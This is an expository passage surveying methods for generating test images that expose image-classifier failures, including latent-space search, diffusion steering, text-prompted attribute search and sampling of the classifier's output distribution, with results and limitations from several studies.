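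To test a classifier that decides whether a face is wearing glasses, Detect first generates a random face. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the classifier's output, and keeps the 15 most influential channels in each coarse or middle layer and the 5 most influential in each fine layer. It then changes these channels one at a time, in the direction that should reduce the classifier's confidence.

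If the confidence falls by more than 40%, a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about pictures, compares the images before and after to check whether the change affected the glasses. If only the eyebrows changed, the correct answer is the same, so the classifier is relying on something irrelevant. If the glasses changed, Detect looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the vision-language model supplies a new label.

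Most other generators assume that a small change preserves the label. Detect can preserve it through a larger change because, for example, thickening a person's eyebrows doesn't remove their glasses. Whether the label is preserved depends on the vision-language model's judgement and on how well the channels separate features, which they do imperfectly. A 40% fall in confidence also doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier's answer is wrong.

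Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognised glasses with similar accuracy, 99.70% for a ResNet-50 network and 99.17% for a vision transformer called SWAG. They found that SWAG responded more to irrelevant features, such as lighting and the width of the face. Among the changes that strongly affected confidence and involved channels that mattered for more than one face, 86 of 415 were irrelevant to glasses for ResNet-50, compared with 113 of 168 for SWAG.

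Detect was also fast. A simplified version without the relevance check took 1.3 seconds per glasses image, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry. The simplified version still came closer to the decision boundary on that task, though Mimicry came closer when testing a car detector. Detect's speed partly depends on access to the classifier's internal weights. An alternative that uses only the classifier's outputs took about 24 times as long to find influential channels, and the channels it found had much less effect.

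Retraining ResNet-50's final layer on a mixture of ordinary faces and Detect's images raised its accuracy on other Detect images from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on ordinary test photographs stayed at 99.7%. The same generator and vision-language model produced both sets of Detect images, so this doesn't show that the classifier would do better on unusual real faces.

### Moving towards other classes in one step

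LATTE, by Duan and colleagues, takes a single step for each seed, whereas SINVAD, Mimicry and the program by Maryam and colleagues need many rounds of trial and error. LATTE encodes a seed image from the dataset and an "anchor" image from a different class, then moves the seed's vector part of the way towards the anchor's. For example, moving a seed at (2, 1) a fifth of the way towards an anchor at (7, 6) gives (3, 2). Each new anchor gives a new direction, so one picture of an 8 can lead to versions closer to a 3, a 9 or any of several 6s.

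LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, a kind of VAE with a fixed "codebook" of vectors learned during training. After altering a vector, LATTE replaces it with the nearest entries in the codebook and decodes those into an image. This helps remove combinations unlike anything the model has learned to generate.

The reasoning behind the anchors is that a classifier tends to be least certain between the regions where it recognises two classes. LATTE doesn't check the scores along the way, so some steps will stop too early to change the answer and others will go far enough to change what the image shows. The tester controls this with a single step-length setting. Duan and colleagues report that LATTE exposed more failures, and more varied ones, than SINVAD, Mimicry and CIT4DNN with matched testing budgets. These failures are changed answers or disagreements between two models, not errors measured against a human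 label.

### Steering a diffusion model with gradients

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called HyNeA. It uses gradients to calculate how to adjust the image-generation process so that the classifier will give a chosen wrong answer, instead of trying many altered vectors.

The method adds a second network to a diffusion model that someone has already trained. The second network is a copy of parts of the first, and the layers that connect them start with all their weights at zero, so at first it has no effect on the picture. For an ImageNet class, HyNeA then works like this:

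1. Start from random noise and let the diffusion model draw an object of the class, such as a goldfish.
2. Check that the classifier recognises it.
3. Choose a wrong class as the target.
4. Calculate how each weight in the added network should change to bring the classifier closer to the target, and adjust the weights slightly.
5. Draw the picture again from the same start, and repeat until the classifier's answer changes.

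The original diffusion model stays the same throughout. The quantity that HyNeA tries to reduce is

loss = √(sum of squared pixel changes) − log p

where p is the classifier's score for the target class. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the second part falls from 2.30 to 0.69. The first part is the L2 distance that DLFuzz also uses, and it discourages large changes to the first picture.

Weissl and colleagues stress that HyNeA needs no existing seed image. It can start from any picture that its diffusion model can draw. But the loss then keeps each test close to that first picture, much as a pixel-changing tool stays close to its seed.

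### What HyNeA costs

Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes, including sharks, hens and pizza. The table gives the average number of times each tool ran the classifier to produce one test, followed by the average running time. The last column shows Maryam and colleagues' diffusion search, which covered only the teddy bear and pizza classes.

| Classifier | HyNeA | Mimicry | Diffusion search |
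|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 25 runs, 94 s | 2,498 runs, 109 s | 700 runs, 206 s |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 25 runs, 98 s | 2,485 runs, 110 s | 282 runs, 190 s |
| ViT-L-16 | 17 runs, 64 s | 2,529 runs, 121 s | 318 runs, 213 s |

HyNeA needed about a hundredth as many classifier runs as Mimicry, but for the first two classifiers it was only 11–13% faster. Each HyNeA run took nearly four seconds, because the calculation has to go backwards through the classifier and every denoising step. A Mimicry run took less than 0.05 seconds. The small number of runs would matter most if the classifier were slow or expensive. However, HyNeA needs the classifier's internal weights, so a tester who can only send images to a classifier over the internet couldn't use it.

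HyNeA's times also varied widely. For WideResNet-50, the standard deviation was 99 seconds, larger than the average. Very small adjustments could take up to 20 minutes per test, while large ones were faster but spoiled the images.

On faces, HyNeA took 221 seconds per test and changed the classifier's answer every time. Mimicry took 52 seconds per test but succeeded in only 1% of its attempts, so it would need nearly an hour and a half for each success. Mimicry depends on a generator that can produce an example of the target class, and the face generator couldn't generate a smiling face, for example, on request.

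### What the generative model hasn't learned

Tests generated by searching a latent space can still stay near known images. SINVAD and LATTE start from dataset images, and LATTE is designed to stay close to them. Methods that start from a random vector can begin at points in that space that no dataset image occupies, but they are limited to what their generative model has learned to produce.

Clamping and truncation both keep a generator's vectors close to familiar values, which is a serious limit when the generator and the classifier learned from the same images. Maryam and colleagues trained each VAE and GAN on the classifier's own training set to make the comparison fair. MNIST has no grey backgrounds, so a GAN trained only on MNIST is unlikely to draw a 9 on grey, even though the classifier wasn't trained on one either.

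Training a generator on more than the classifier's data may help. Chen and colleagues adapted StyleGANs already trained on large collections of faces, dogs and cars to each task, because they expected a generator trained only on the classifier's data to learn fewer features. Maryam and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to digits after it had been trained on many other pictures.

### Where the seed and the expected answer come from

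To report a failure, each method needs a starting point and something to compare the classifier's answer with.

| Method | Starting point | What the classifier's answer is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search with a VAE | Encoded test image | Label from the dataset |
| Genetic search with a GAN | Random vector | Class requested from the GAN |
| Genetic search with Stable Diffusion | Random vector | Class named in the text prompt |
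| SINVAD | Encoded test image | Classifier's own answer for that image |
| Dunn and colleagues' method | Random vector | Class requested from the GAN |
| CIT4DNN | Systematically chosen vectors | Another network's answer |
| Mimicry | Random vector | Class requested from StyleGAN |
| Detect | Random vector | Classifier's own first answer, with a vision-language model judging the change |
| LATTE | Encoded dataset image | Classifier's own answer for that image, or another network's |
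| HyNeA on ImageNet | Random noise | Class requested from the diffusion model |
| HyNeA on faces | Random noise | Classifier's own first answer |

Only the VAE version of the genetic search compares the classifier's answer with a label that a person gave to a real image. That label describes the original photograph, and the VAE's copy may be too blurry for the label to apply, so Maryam and colleagues' program classifies the copy before changing anything. SINVAD and LATTE compare the classifier's answer for each new image with its answer for the original, so blur alone could change the answer and look like a failure.

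The GAN and diffusion versions have no original photograph, so they rely on the conditioning to determine what the first image shows. But a model conditioned on "teddy bear" sometimes generates a brown smudge. Maryam and colleagues' program keeps the seed only if the classifier under test also labels it a teddy bear. Mimicry makes the same check and generates another image if the classifier gives a different label. On ImageNet, HyNeA also requires the classifier to recognise the first image.

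### A failure can disappear before the search begins

This check relies on the classifier being tested, so it can go wrong in two ways. If the model generates a clear teddy bear and the classifier labels it a dog, the program discards the image, even though the classifier has already made a real error. If the model generates something that isn't a bear and the classifier labels it a bear, the program keeps the image with the wrong label. If the classifier's answer later changes, the new answer may be correct, but the program will count it as an error.

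Suppose a model generates 100 images of teddy bears, of which 90 show a bear and 10 do not. If the classifier recognises 80 of the 90 bears and rejects the 10 images without a bear, the check keeps 80 images as seeds and removes 20. Ten of the removed images show bears that the classifier missed, so they are true failures that the tester could have had without any search.

Weißl and colleagues acknowledge that a misclassified first image is "already failure-inducing". For Mimicry, it makes sense to reject that image and draw another, because a search for the boundary of class 5 should start with an image that the classifier considers a 5. Rejecting such images is harder to defend when testers judge a classifier by its number of failures, because the count leaves out the errors on the rejected images.

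When the classifier doesn't accept a seed's first image confidently enough, the adaptive method of Merabishvili and colleagues gradually lowers ψ until the classifier accepts the image, then starts the search there. On MNIST, this produced 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, and 12 of the 15 came from seeds that the program would otherwise have discarded. Without truncation, the search needed 504 seeds to produce 11. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method barely helped, producing 13 valid failures from 255 seeds, compared with 13 from 275 without it. The method still discards the first image, even though the classifier may have misclassified it.

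A simpler remedy is to have a person look at the rejected images. Maryam and colleagues produced 1,500 seeds across five tasks and three generative models, and the classifiers misclassified 392 of them. At the 1.7 seconds per image that Byun and Rayadurgam needed for digits, checking all 392 would take about 11 minutes.

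## Can a class name or written description replace the starting image?

A text-to-image model can generate a new picture for every test. For example, the tester asks for a photograph of a fly on a flower, takes "fly" as the correct answer and records every picture that the classifier puts in another class. This needs no existing photograph, and even the first picture counts as a failure if it is misclassified, whereas the latent searches that Maryam and colleagues compared would discard it. The requested class replaces the seed's label, so a true failure is a picture that people recognize as the requested class but the classifier assigns to another.

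When a dataset labels a photograph "fly", someone has usually looked at it and seen a fly. The label on an image generated from a prompt records only what the tester asked for, so it is only as reliable as the image model.

### Adversarial images from a class label

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a class label in this way before good text-to-image models existed. They trained a GAN conditioned on a class, such as the digit 3. Then they searched for a latent vector z whose image the classifier would put in a chosen wrong class, by reducing

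loss = −log p + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − z⁰ᵢ| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log q

As in HyNeA's loss, p is the classifier's score for the wrong class. The second term compares z with z⁰, the random vector where the search began. Each number in the vector can move by up to ε without penalty. With ε = 0.1, a move of 0.08 adds nothing to the term and a move of 0.3 adds 0.2. Without this term, the search might end at the same image every time. In the last term, q is the score that a second classifier, trained along with the GAN, gives the requested class. This term favours images that the second classifier still recognises as that class. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

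Song and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, check the labels. Five workers viewed each image and either chose a class or clicked a button to say it showed none of them, and the majority answer was used. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority answer matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small pixel changes can't alter the answer for some share of the images. For the stronger one, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 provably causes errors on no more than 5.8% of images. For each digit, they made 1,000 images that this classifier got wrong, and the workers saw the requested digit in 88.8% of them. For the other classifier, the figure was 86.6%. The proofs still hold, because they cover only images close to a known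 one. Against classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes, the attack succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on telling women's faces from men's.

Like the results of other searches for errors, these figures don't measure how often the classifiers fail on ordinary images. Most of the images fooled only the classifier they were made for. Five other classifiers correctly labeled 77–95% of the valid MNIST images from one attack.

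### Turning errors into descriptions

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked for written descriptions that make errors more likely. For a class y, they wanted a description d such that

P(classifier is wrong, given y and d) > P(classifier is wrong, given y alone)

They estimated both probabilities by drawing pictures with Imagen, a text-to-image model, and counting the errors. For flies, the method works like this:

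1. Draw many pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and record how often the classifier gets them wrong. This is the baseline.
2. Group the misclassified pictures by the classifier's answer and by how similar they look.
3. Use a captioning model, which describes pictures in words, to write a caption for each group. The caption has to begin with the original prompt, so it still names the class.
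4. Draw new pictures from the caption and compare their failure rate with the baseline.
5. Shorten the caption by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives.

One caption mentioned a blurred green background and a yellow flower. The shortened version kept only "it is on a flower".

The researchers counted only serious errors. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words in families, and ignored a mistake if any of the classifier's top three answers was in the right family. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier.

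| Class | Added description | Any serious error | One particular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly | It is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The flower made the bee error about 500 times as likely, and the net made the fence error more than 3,700 times as likely, but both errors remained rare. For each prompt, Wiles and colleagues kept generating images until they had 20 examples of the specific error. The plain Persian cat prompt required 9.1 million images, and the whole table required about 15 million.

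The classifier did much worse on real photographs, with error rates on ImageNet's test images of 16% for Persian cats, 8% for flies and 18% for crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suggest this is because Imagen generates more typical examples than the dataset contains. A low failure rate on generated pictures is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is reliable, and the difference between two prompts' failure rates is more informative than either rate alone.

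To collect failures in bulk, they captioned the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of real images that classifiers tend to get wrong, and generated up to 1,000 images per caption. This produced 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50 misclassified 78% of them, and three networks also trained on a larger image collection misclassified 39–53%. Song and colleagues' digits fooled other networks much less often, possibly because the search that produced them exploited the quirks of one classifier, while a flower or a net can mislead any classifier that relies too much on backgrounds.

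### Do the same errors occur in real photographs?

The errors might come from flaws in Imagen's pictures, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with other image models. The classifier labeled none of DALL·E 2's 30 pictures of flies as bees, but it labeled nine of 30 as bees when the flies were on flowers. The same error occurred in under 1% of Imagen's pictures, so its frequency depends heavily on the image model.

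They also collected 30 photographs from each of four Google image searches. The number of flies that the classifier called bees rose from zero to two when the search included a flower, and the number of crayfish that it called chain-link fences rose from zero to four when the search included a net.

A larger check covered 36 more errors, using five ResNet-50 networks and 100 photographs per prompt. The description raised the error rate in six cases. For example, the networks misclassified 1.1% of robins as hummingbirds, but the rate rose to 10.3% when the prompt described a flying robin. For the other 30 errors, no photograph from either prompt caused the error.

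Wiles and colleagues think that 100 photographs were probably too few to reveal these errors. This is plausible for most of the errors, but not all. The classifier labeled 42% of Imagen's images of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. If the rate for real feather boas were even a tenth of that, the classifier should have mislabeled about four of the 100 photographs this way. Either the photographs didn't fit the description well or the error was largely specific to Imagen's images.

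### Searching combinations of attributes

A prompt that names only the class can leave out whole kinds of image. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 images from the prompt "an image of a car". They then used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text, to sort the images into 100 kinds by colour, background and type of car. At least one kind made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named each kind equally often, every kind made up at least 0.5%.

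PromptAttack starts with an expert's list of attributes and fills in a template with different values for them. For minivans, the attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, with 18,720 possible combinations. The researchers tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. At 16 pictures per combination, this took 19,680 pictures instead of 299,520.

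They ranked the combinations by the median of the classifier's scores for the 16 pictures. If two of the pictures didn't show a minivan, their low scores would pull down the mean but hardly affect the median.

One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest. A vision transformer misclassified 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowploughs, although it classified minivans correctly when only one of these attributes was changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and found in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the front, where a plough would be.

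Among other classifiers, VGG16 made the error on 25% of these pictures and ConvNeXt-B on 1%. Metzen and colleagues take ConvNeXt-B's low error rate as a sign that the pictures do show minivans. They also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. ConvNeXt-B called six of them snowploughs, and VGG16 called eight of them snowploughs. The generated pictures therefore made ConvNeXt-B look much more reliable than the photographs did, though 16 photographs are a small sample.

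The method can also reveal bias against groups of people. A search over age, gender, region, hair and background found that one classifier labeled up to 25% of the pictures of some groups, such as old African men with long hair, as "ape".

### How many pictures does a search need?

If a tester chooses five attributes with four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 50 pictures of each would total 51,200.

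Pairwise coverage, as in the small CIT4DNN example, needs far fewer combinations. Any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and 16 combinations are enough to cover every such pair across all five attributes. Covering every triple of values takes 64 combinations.

| Strategy | Combinations tested | Pictures at 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| Every pair of values | 16 | 800 |
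| Every three-way combination | 64 | 3,200 |
| Adaptive search, at the savings reported for dogs | About 300–410 | About 15,000–20,500 |

Pairwise coverage needs 98% fewer pictures than testing every combination, but it can miss errors that occur only when three attributes combine. If the values included orange, snow and a rear view, a pairwise set would have only a one-in-four chance of containing all three together, because its 16 combinations can include only 16 of the 64 possible triples for those attributes.

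An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose what to test next. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, tested adaptive search on a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a dog. They wrote 1,032 descriptions of dogs that varied in weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint. Generating 50 usable pictures for each took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Using the saved results, they could replay different search strategies and see how quickly each found the descriptions on which the classifier did worst.

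Bayesian optimisation, the best strategy they tried, works as follows:

1. Test 10 random descriptions.
2. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts accuracy from the attributes.
3. Test the description that seems most likely to give a lower accuracy than any found so far.
4. Add the result, update the model and return to step 3.

For example, if the classifier has done badly on blue dogs and on dogs at night, the search will soon try a blue dog at night. The search found all of the worst 10% of descriptions after testing roughly 300–410 of the 1,032, which would take 60–80 hours instead of 200. Combinatorial testing, the approach PromptAttack uses, was hardly better than random selection. Like CIT4DNN, it does not use the classifier's scores.

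Le Coz and colleagues chose a statistical model that adds up the separate effects of the attributes, so it would have trouble predicting an error like the snowplough one, which appears only when several attributes occur together. They acknowledge that the search may miss a description that is difficult for an unusual reason.

Fifty pictures per description are also enough to find only fairly common errors. At the 0.72% rate that Wiles and colleagues found for flies on flowers, there is about a 70% chance that none of the 50 pictures will produce the bee error.

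*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to choose the words in each prompt. The prompt template described an animal's colour, appearance and gesture, and the background, weather and viewing angle. After up to eight generations, a ResNet-101 classifier misclassified 84.7% of the resulting Midjourney pictures, compared with 4.1% for plain prompts, 36.5% for random words and 37.6% for combinatorial testing. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" often led to errors, and the paper reports that these conditions cause errors in real photographs too.

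Some of the 84.7% may not be true failures. The score that guides the search is

fitness = share of pictures misclassified + 0.1 × CLIP similarity to the animal's name

If the similarity falls by 0.1, the fitness falls by only 0.01, but one more error among eight pictures raises the fitness by 0.125. The fitness function therefore gives little weight to keeping the animal easy to recognise.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) uses another method for reducing the number of tests, borrowed from experimental statistics. Testing every combination of five attributes with two values each takes 32 tests. A suitable set of eight combinations can separate the attributes' individual effects from one another, though not from all their interactions. The experiments used drawing programs with exact settings. Sarkar notes that diffusion models separate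 attributes less cleanly and that the method still needs testing on them.

### When the image model draws the wrong thing

A small share of pictures that don't show the requested class can account for most of the reported failures. Suppose a model generates 10,000 pictures of "flies", but 100 show something else. If the classifier labels those 100 correctly and mislabels 50 of the pictures that do show flies, the tester will record 150 failures, but only 50 will be classifier errors.

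Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 3.95% showed the wrong class and 1.45% showed something from the wrong family. The porcupine was the only class Imagen systematically drew wrong, and they conclude that the model is generally reliable. But 1.45% is higher than any baseline failure rate in their main experiment, so when errors are rare, someone still has to check the misclassified pictures.

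Comparing two prompts partly controls for the image generator's mistakes. If Imagen draws flies wrongly just as often with a flower as without one, those mistakes can't explain the increase in the classifier's errors. But a longer description can make the image less accurate. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture contained the lemon but no visible saltshaker.

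Ambiguous class names cause another kind of mistake. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examines a version of ImageNet generated from prompts containing only class names. For "redbone", a breed of American hound, the image model drew people. Wiles and colleagues add the family in brackets, as in "fly (insect)", but still list words with two meanings as a problem. A "walking stick", for example, can be a cane or an insect.

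Metzen and colleagues reduced such mistakes by giving the class name extra weight in the prompt. They admit that the median won't help if most of the pictures for a description don't show the class, and that there is no reliable way to identify these false alarms without a human check.

Le Coz and colleagues used CLIP to filter their pictures, keeping only those it matched to the requested description rather than any of the other 1,031. For some descriptions, they had to generate hundreds of pictures to get 50 that passed. A strict filter can also remove good pictures that CLIP misclassifies, and those pictures may be difficult for other classifiers too. Some odd pictures still passed. Almost all the green dogs in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, but changing rain to snow in the prompt fixed this. Poor accuracy on the rainy version may therefore be due more to the cartoon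 style than to the weather.

### What the image model rarely draws

PromptAttack used Stable Diffusion 1.5. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more than 247,000 groups of prompts that this model draws wrongly, and linked these failures to a shortage of relevant training images. The rare combinations that a tester most wants to check may therefore be the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

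Image models also generate some things far too often. By one estimate, only one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues saw blue crayfish in 9% of the Imagen pictures they inspected. Errors on blue crayfish would therefore be easy to find and would look far more common than they are.

Other scenes rarely appear unless the prompt asks for them. ImageNet's training set includes a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which an image model would be unlikely to draw when asked only for a lawnmower. Wiles and colleagues report that their automatic search found that a green background raised the rate of serious errors on Persian cats to 0.64%, but missed a prompt placing the cat in snow, which raised the rate to 8.15%.

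They reply that the method can find failures but can't prove that there are none, and that the same is true of a fixed dataset or photographs from the web. They suggest reducing the bias with better prompts or a more active search for failures. Metzen and colleagues add that some features, such as the layout of a scene, are hard to put into words. They also warn that if an image model can't generate images of a marginalised group, the test can't show how badly a classifier performs on that group.

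### Newer image models and features nobody listed

Newer image generators don't always produce better test images. In an experiment with planted errors, Metzen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 revealed the errors much better than versions 2.0 and 2.1 did. They suggest that version 1.5 followed prompts more faithfully.

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) used Flux, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, to turn written requirements into tests. Prompts alone still didn't produce images that matched their driving data. When they asked for a view through a car's windscreen, Flux drew some cars driving the other way and varied the height of the camera. So they trained Flux further on dataset images that fitted each requirement. This makes the pictures more like the data the classifier was built for, but probably less likely to show anything the dataset lacks.

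Their requirements can also make the expected answer more likely to be correct. Under one requirement, an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must be labeled as a bird, and any of ImageNet's 59 bird classes will do. If Flux draws a goldfinch instead of a robin, the expected answer is still correct. The researchers tested 23 requirements on four datasets, using classifiers that included three for ImageNet with 85–87% accuracy, and report that the pictures revealed faults.

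Some recent tools combine descriptions with a starting image. *DILLEMA* (2025) captions an existing image, uses a language model to change the description and has a diffusion model redraw the scene with the same layout. Mechanical Turk workers mostly agreed that the results were valid and realistic.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of features that nobody thought to describe. Its tool starts with images that a network handles correctly and a tree of features, with broad ones such as "vehicle" at the top and details such as colour below. A diffusion model changes one feature at a time, and a vision-language model looks for what the failures have in common. The tool uses the results to choose which branches to explore next. In a test of a driving network that should not accelerate towards a nearby vehicle, changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green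 or teal consistently caused failures. The tool found teal even though it wasn't in the original tree.

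## Can images be sampled first and labelled afterwards?

A tester who asks an image model for a fly has chosen the correct label before the image is generated. A tester can also choose images by what the classifier outputs for them and ask people afterwards what they show. This needs neither a seed nor an expected class. If the search allows any combination of pixels, it could in principle reach even a 9 on a grey background. But someone has to look at the images before anyone knows whether the classifier was wrong.

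### High scores for unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random images and searched for ones that a classifier would label with high confidence. They tested LeNet, which got 0.94% of MNIST digits wrong, and AlexNet, which got 42.6% of ImageNet photographs wrong. Their search used MAP-Elites, as DeepHyperion does, but kept the highest-scoring image for each class, whereas DeepHyperion keeps the worst-behaving image for each combination of features.

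Nguyen and colleagues altered images either by changing the pixels directly or by changing a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Such networks tend to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. Visitors to an art website had already used them to make recognisable pictures, so the researchers hoped their search would also produce recognisable pictures.

On MNIST, both the pixel method and the pattern method produced images that LeNet assigned to a digit with 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like handwriting. The pixel method did this in fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, the pixel method reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The pattern method reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

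Many of the patterns contained features typical of their class. The "starfish" had starfish orange and water blue, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Such details are enough to separate one class from the other 999, so an image can score highly without showing the whole object.

These unrecognisable images are invalid, so they aren't true failures. But the classifier could spread its score over many classes instead of giving one label 99.99% confidence. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can give a high score to an image that contains nothing it was built to recognise. It doesn't measure how often the classifier misreads legible images, or how often a camera would capture unrecognisable patterns like these by chance.

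Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is that a classifier learns to estimate p(y | x), the probability of class y given image x, and divides the whole input space among its classes. Training images fill only a small part of each class's region, so an image can lie deep inside a region but far from all of them. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of seeing image x, could give less weight to its classification when p(x) was low. Some testers now use VAEs in a similar way to reject invalid images.

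Using several networks is only a partial safeguard. When the search used the averaged scores of three ImageNet networks, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Retraining the networks with an extra class for "fooling images" gave mixed results. On MNIST, the search kept finding new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, even over 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, a single round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the art website in the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method.

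### Counting the images behind each output

Nguyen and colleagues' search shows that such images exist but not how common they are. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, 2023) tried to estimate how many of all possible images lead to each output.

Their classifiers distinguish the digits 0 and 1 and return one number, called a logit. A positive logit means "1", a negative one means "0", and a logit further from zero means more confidence. A logit of 5, for example, corresponds to a score of 99.3% for "1". The researchers divided the range of logits into bins and estimated the number of images in each bin, which gives the classifier's output distribution.

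There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images of MNIST's size, too many to go through one by one. Random sampling also fails, because almost every random image looks like static and produces an output in the same narrow range. A tester would practically never reach the outputs that real digits produce.

Physicists have a similar problem when they count the states that a system can have at each energy level, and they solve it with the Wang–Landau algorithm. The algorithm moves from image to image and keeps a running estimate S for each bin, the logarithm of the number of images in it:

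1. Propose a small change that turns the current image x into x′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) · q), where S(x) is the estimate for the bin that contains x, and q corrects for some changes being more likely proposals than others.
3. Add a small amount to S for the bin where the sampler now is.
4. When the sampler has visited all the bins about equally often, halve that amount, reset the visit counts and continue.

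Each visit to a bin raises its S, which makes the sampler more likely to move to bins it has visited less. Suppose there are two bins, with 1,000,000 images in A and 1,000 in B, and the sampler proposes images completely at random. Without S, it would spend 99.9% of its time in A. Once S is accurate, it accepts every proposed move from A to B but only one in 1,000 from B to A. It then spends half its time in each bin, and the difference between the two values of S gives the ratio of their sizes.

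For a neural network, this still isn't enough if the sampler changes pixels at random. On one classifier, the original algorithm took about ten days and 60 million steps to cover logits from −55 to −53. Liu and colleagues used the network's gradients to favour pixel changes that lead to less-visited outputs. Their version covered logits from −55 to 18 in two rounds of the four steps.

They checked the method on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, of which there are only 33,554,432. The estimated distribution almost exactly matched the one found by counting every image.

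The main experiment used a small convolutional network with 97.8% accuracy on MNIST's 0s and 1s. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12, but most possible images had logits around −55. The network therefore labels most meaningless images "0" with far more confidence than it does any real 0. The researchers inspected hundreds of the sampled images, including some with the same logits as real digits, and found no recognisable digits. Black backgrounds became more common as the logit rose, which suggests that the network relies partly on the background to recognise a 1.

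The exact counts are less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of −20 are e^2000 (about 10^869) times rarer than those in the largest group, and images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 (about 10^2389) times rarer. The second figure can't be right, because only about 10^1888 images are possible. They acknowledge that they have no proof the sampler settles on the correct distribution. The sampler was still running on a larger network, ResNet-18, when they reported their results, and they say ImageNet-sized pictures will need faster samplers.

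### Estimating errors from people's ratings

A follow-up paper uses this sampler to estimate how far a classifier's predictions differ from people's judgements. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, took sample images from each bin and had people rate them from 0 (not a 1 at all) to 1 (clearly a 1). Let r(z) be the average rating in the bin with logit z, and ρ(z) the share of all possible images in that bin. If the classifier answers "1" whenever the logit is at least λ, the share of those answers that people would accept is

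precision(λ) = Σ r(z) · ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

Both sums run over the bins with z ≥ λ. The share of wrong "1" answers is 1 − precision(λ).

Suppose there are three such bins. The table uses numbers of images instead of shares, which gives the same result.

| Logit | Images in the bin | Average rating | Estimated number of real 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900,000 | 0.1 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 0.5 | 45,000 |
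| 15 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 |

With λ = 5, 144,000 of the 1,000,000 "1" answers are correct, a precision of 14.4%. Averaging the three ratings would have given 50%. Raising λ to 10 improves the precision to 54% (54,000 of 100,000) but loses 90,000 of the 144,000 real 1s.

In practice, one bin can be so much larger than the others that its rating alone almost determines the result. The ratings also differed greatly between classifiers with similar accuracy. The table shows results for three of these classifiers at the highest logits the paper lists. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an automatic score that compares generated and real images using another network's features. A lower FID is meant to indicate more realistic images.

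| Classifier | Accuracy on test images | Logits | Average human rating | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | 9–12 | 0 | 346–365 |
| Simple fully connected network | 99.95% | 14–17 | 0.48–0.73 | 431–437 |
| ResNet trained with added noise | 99.95% | 40–43 | 0.83–0.90 | 360–376 |

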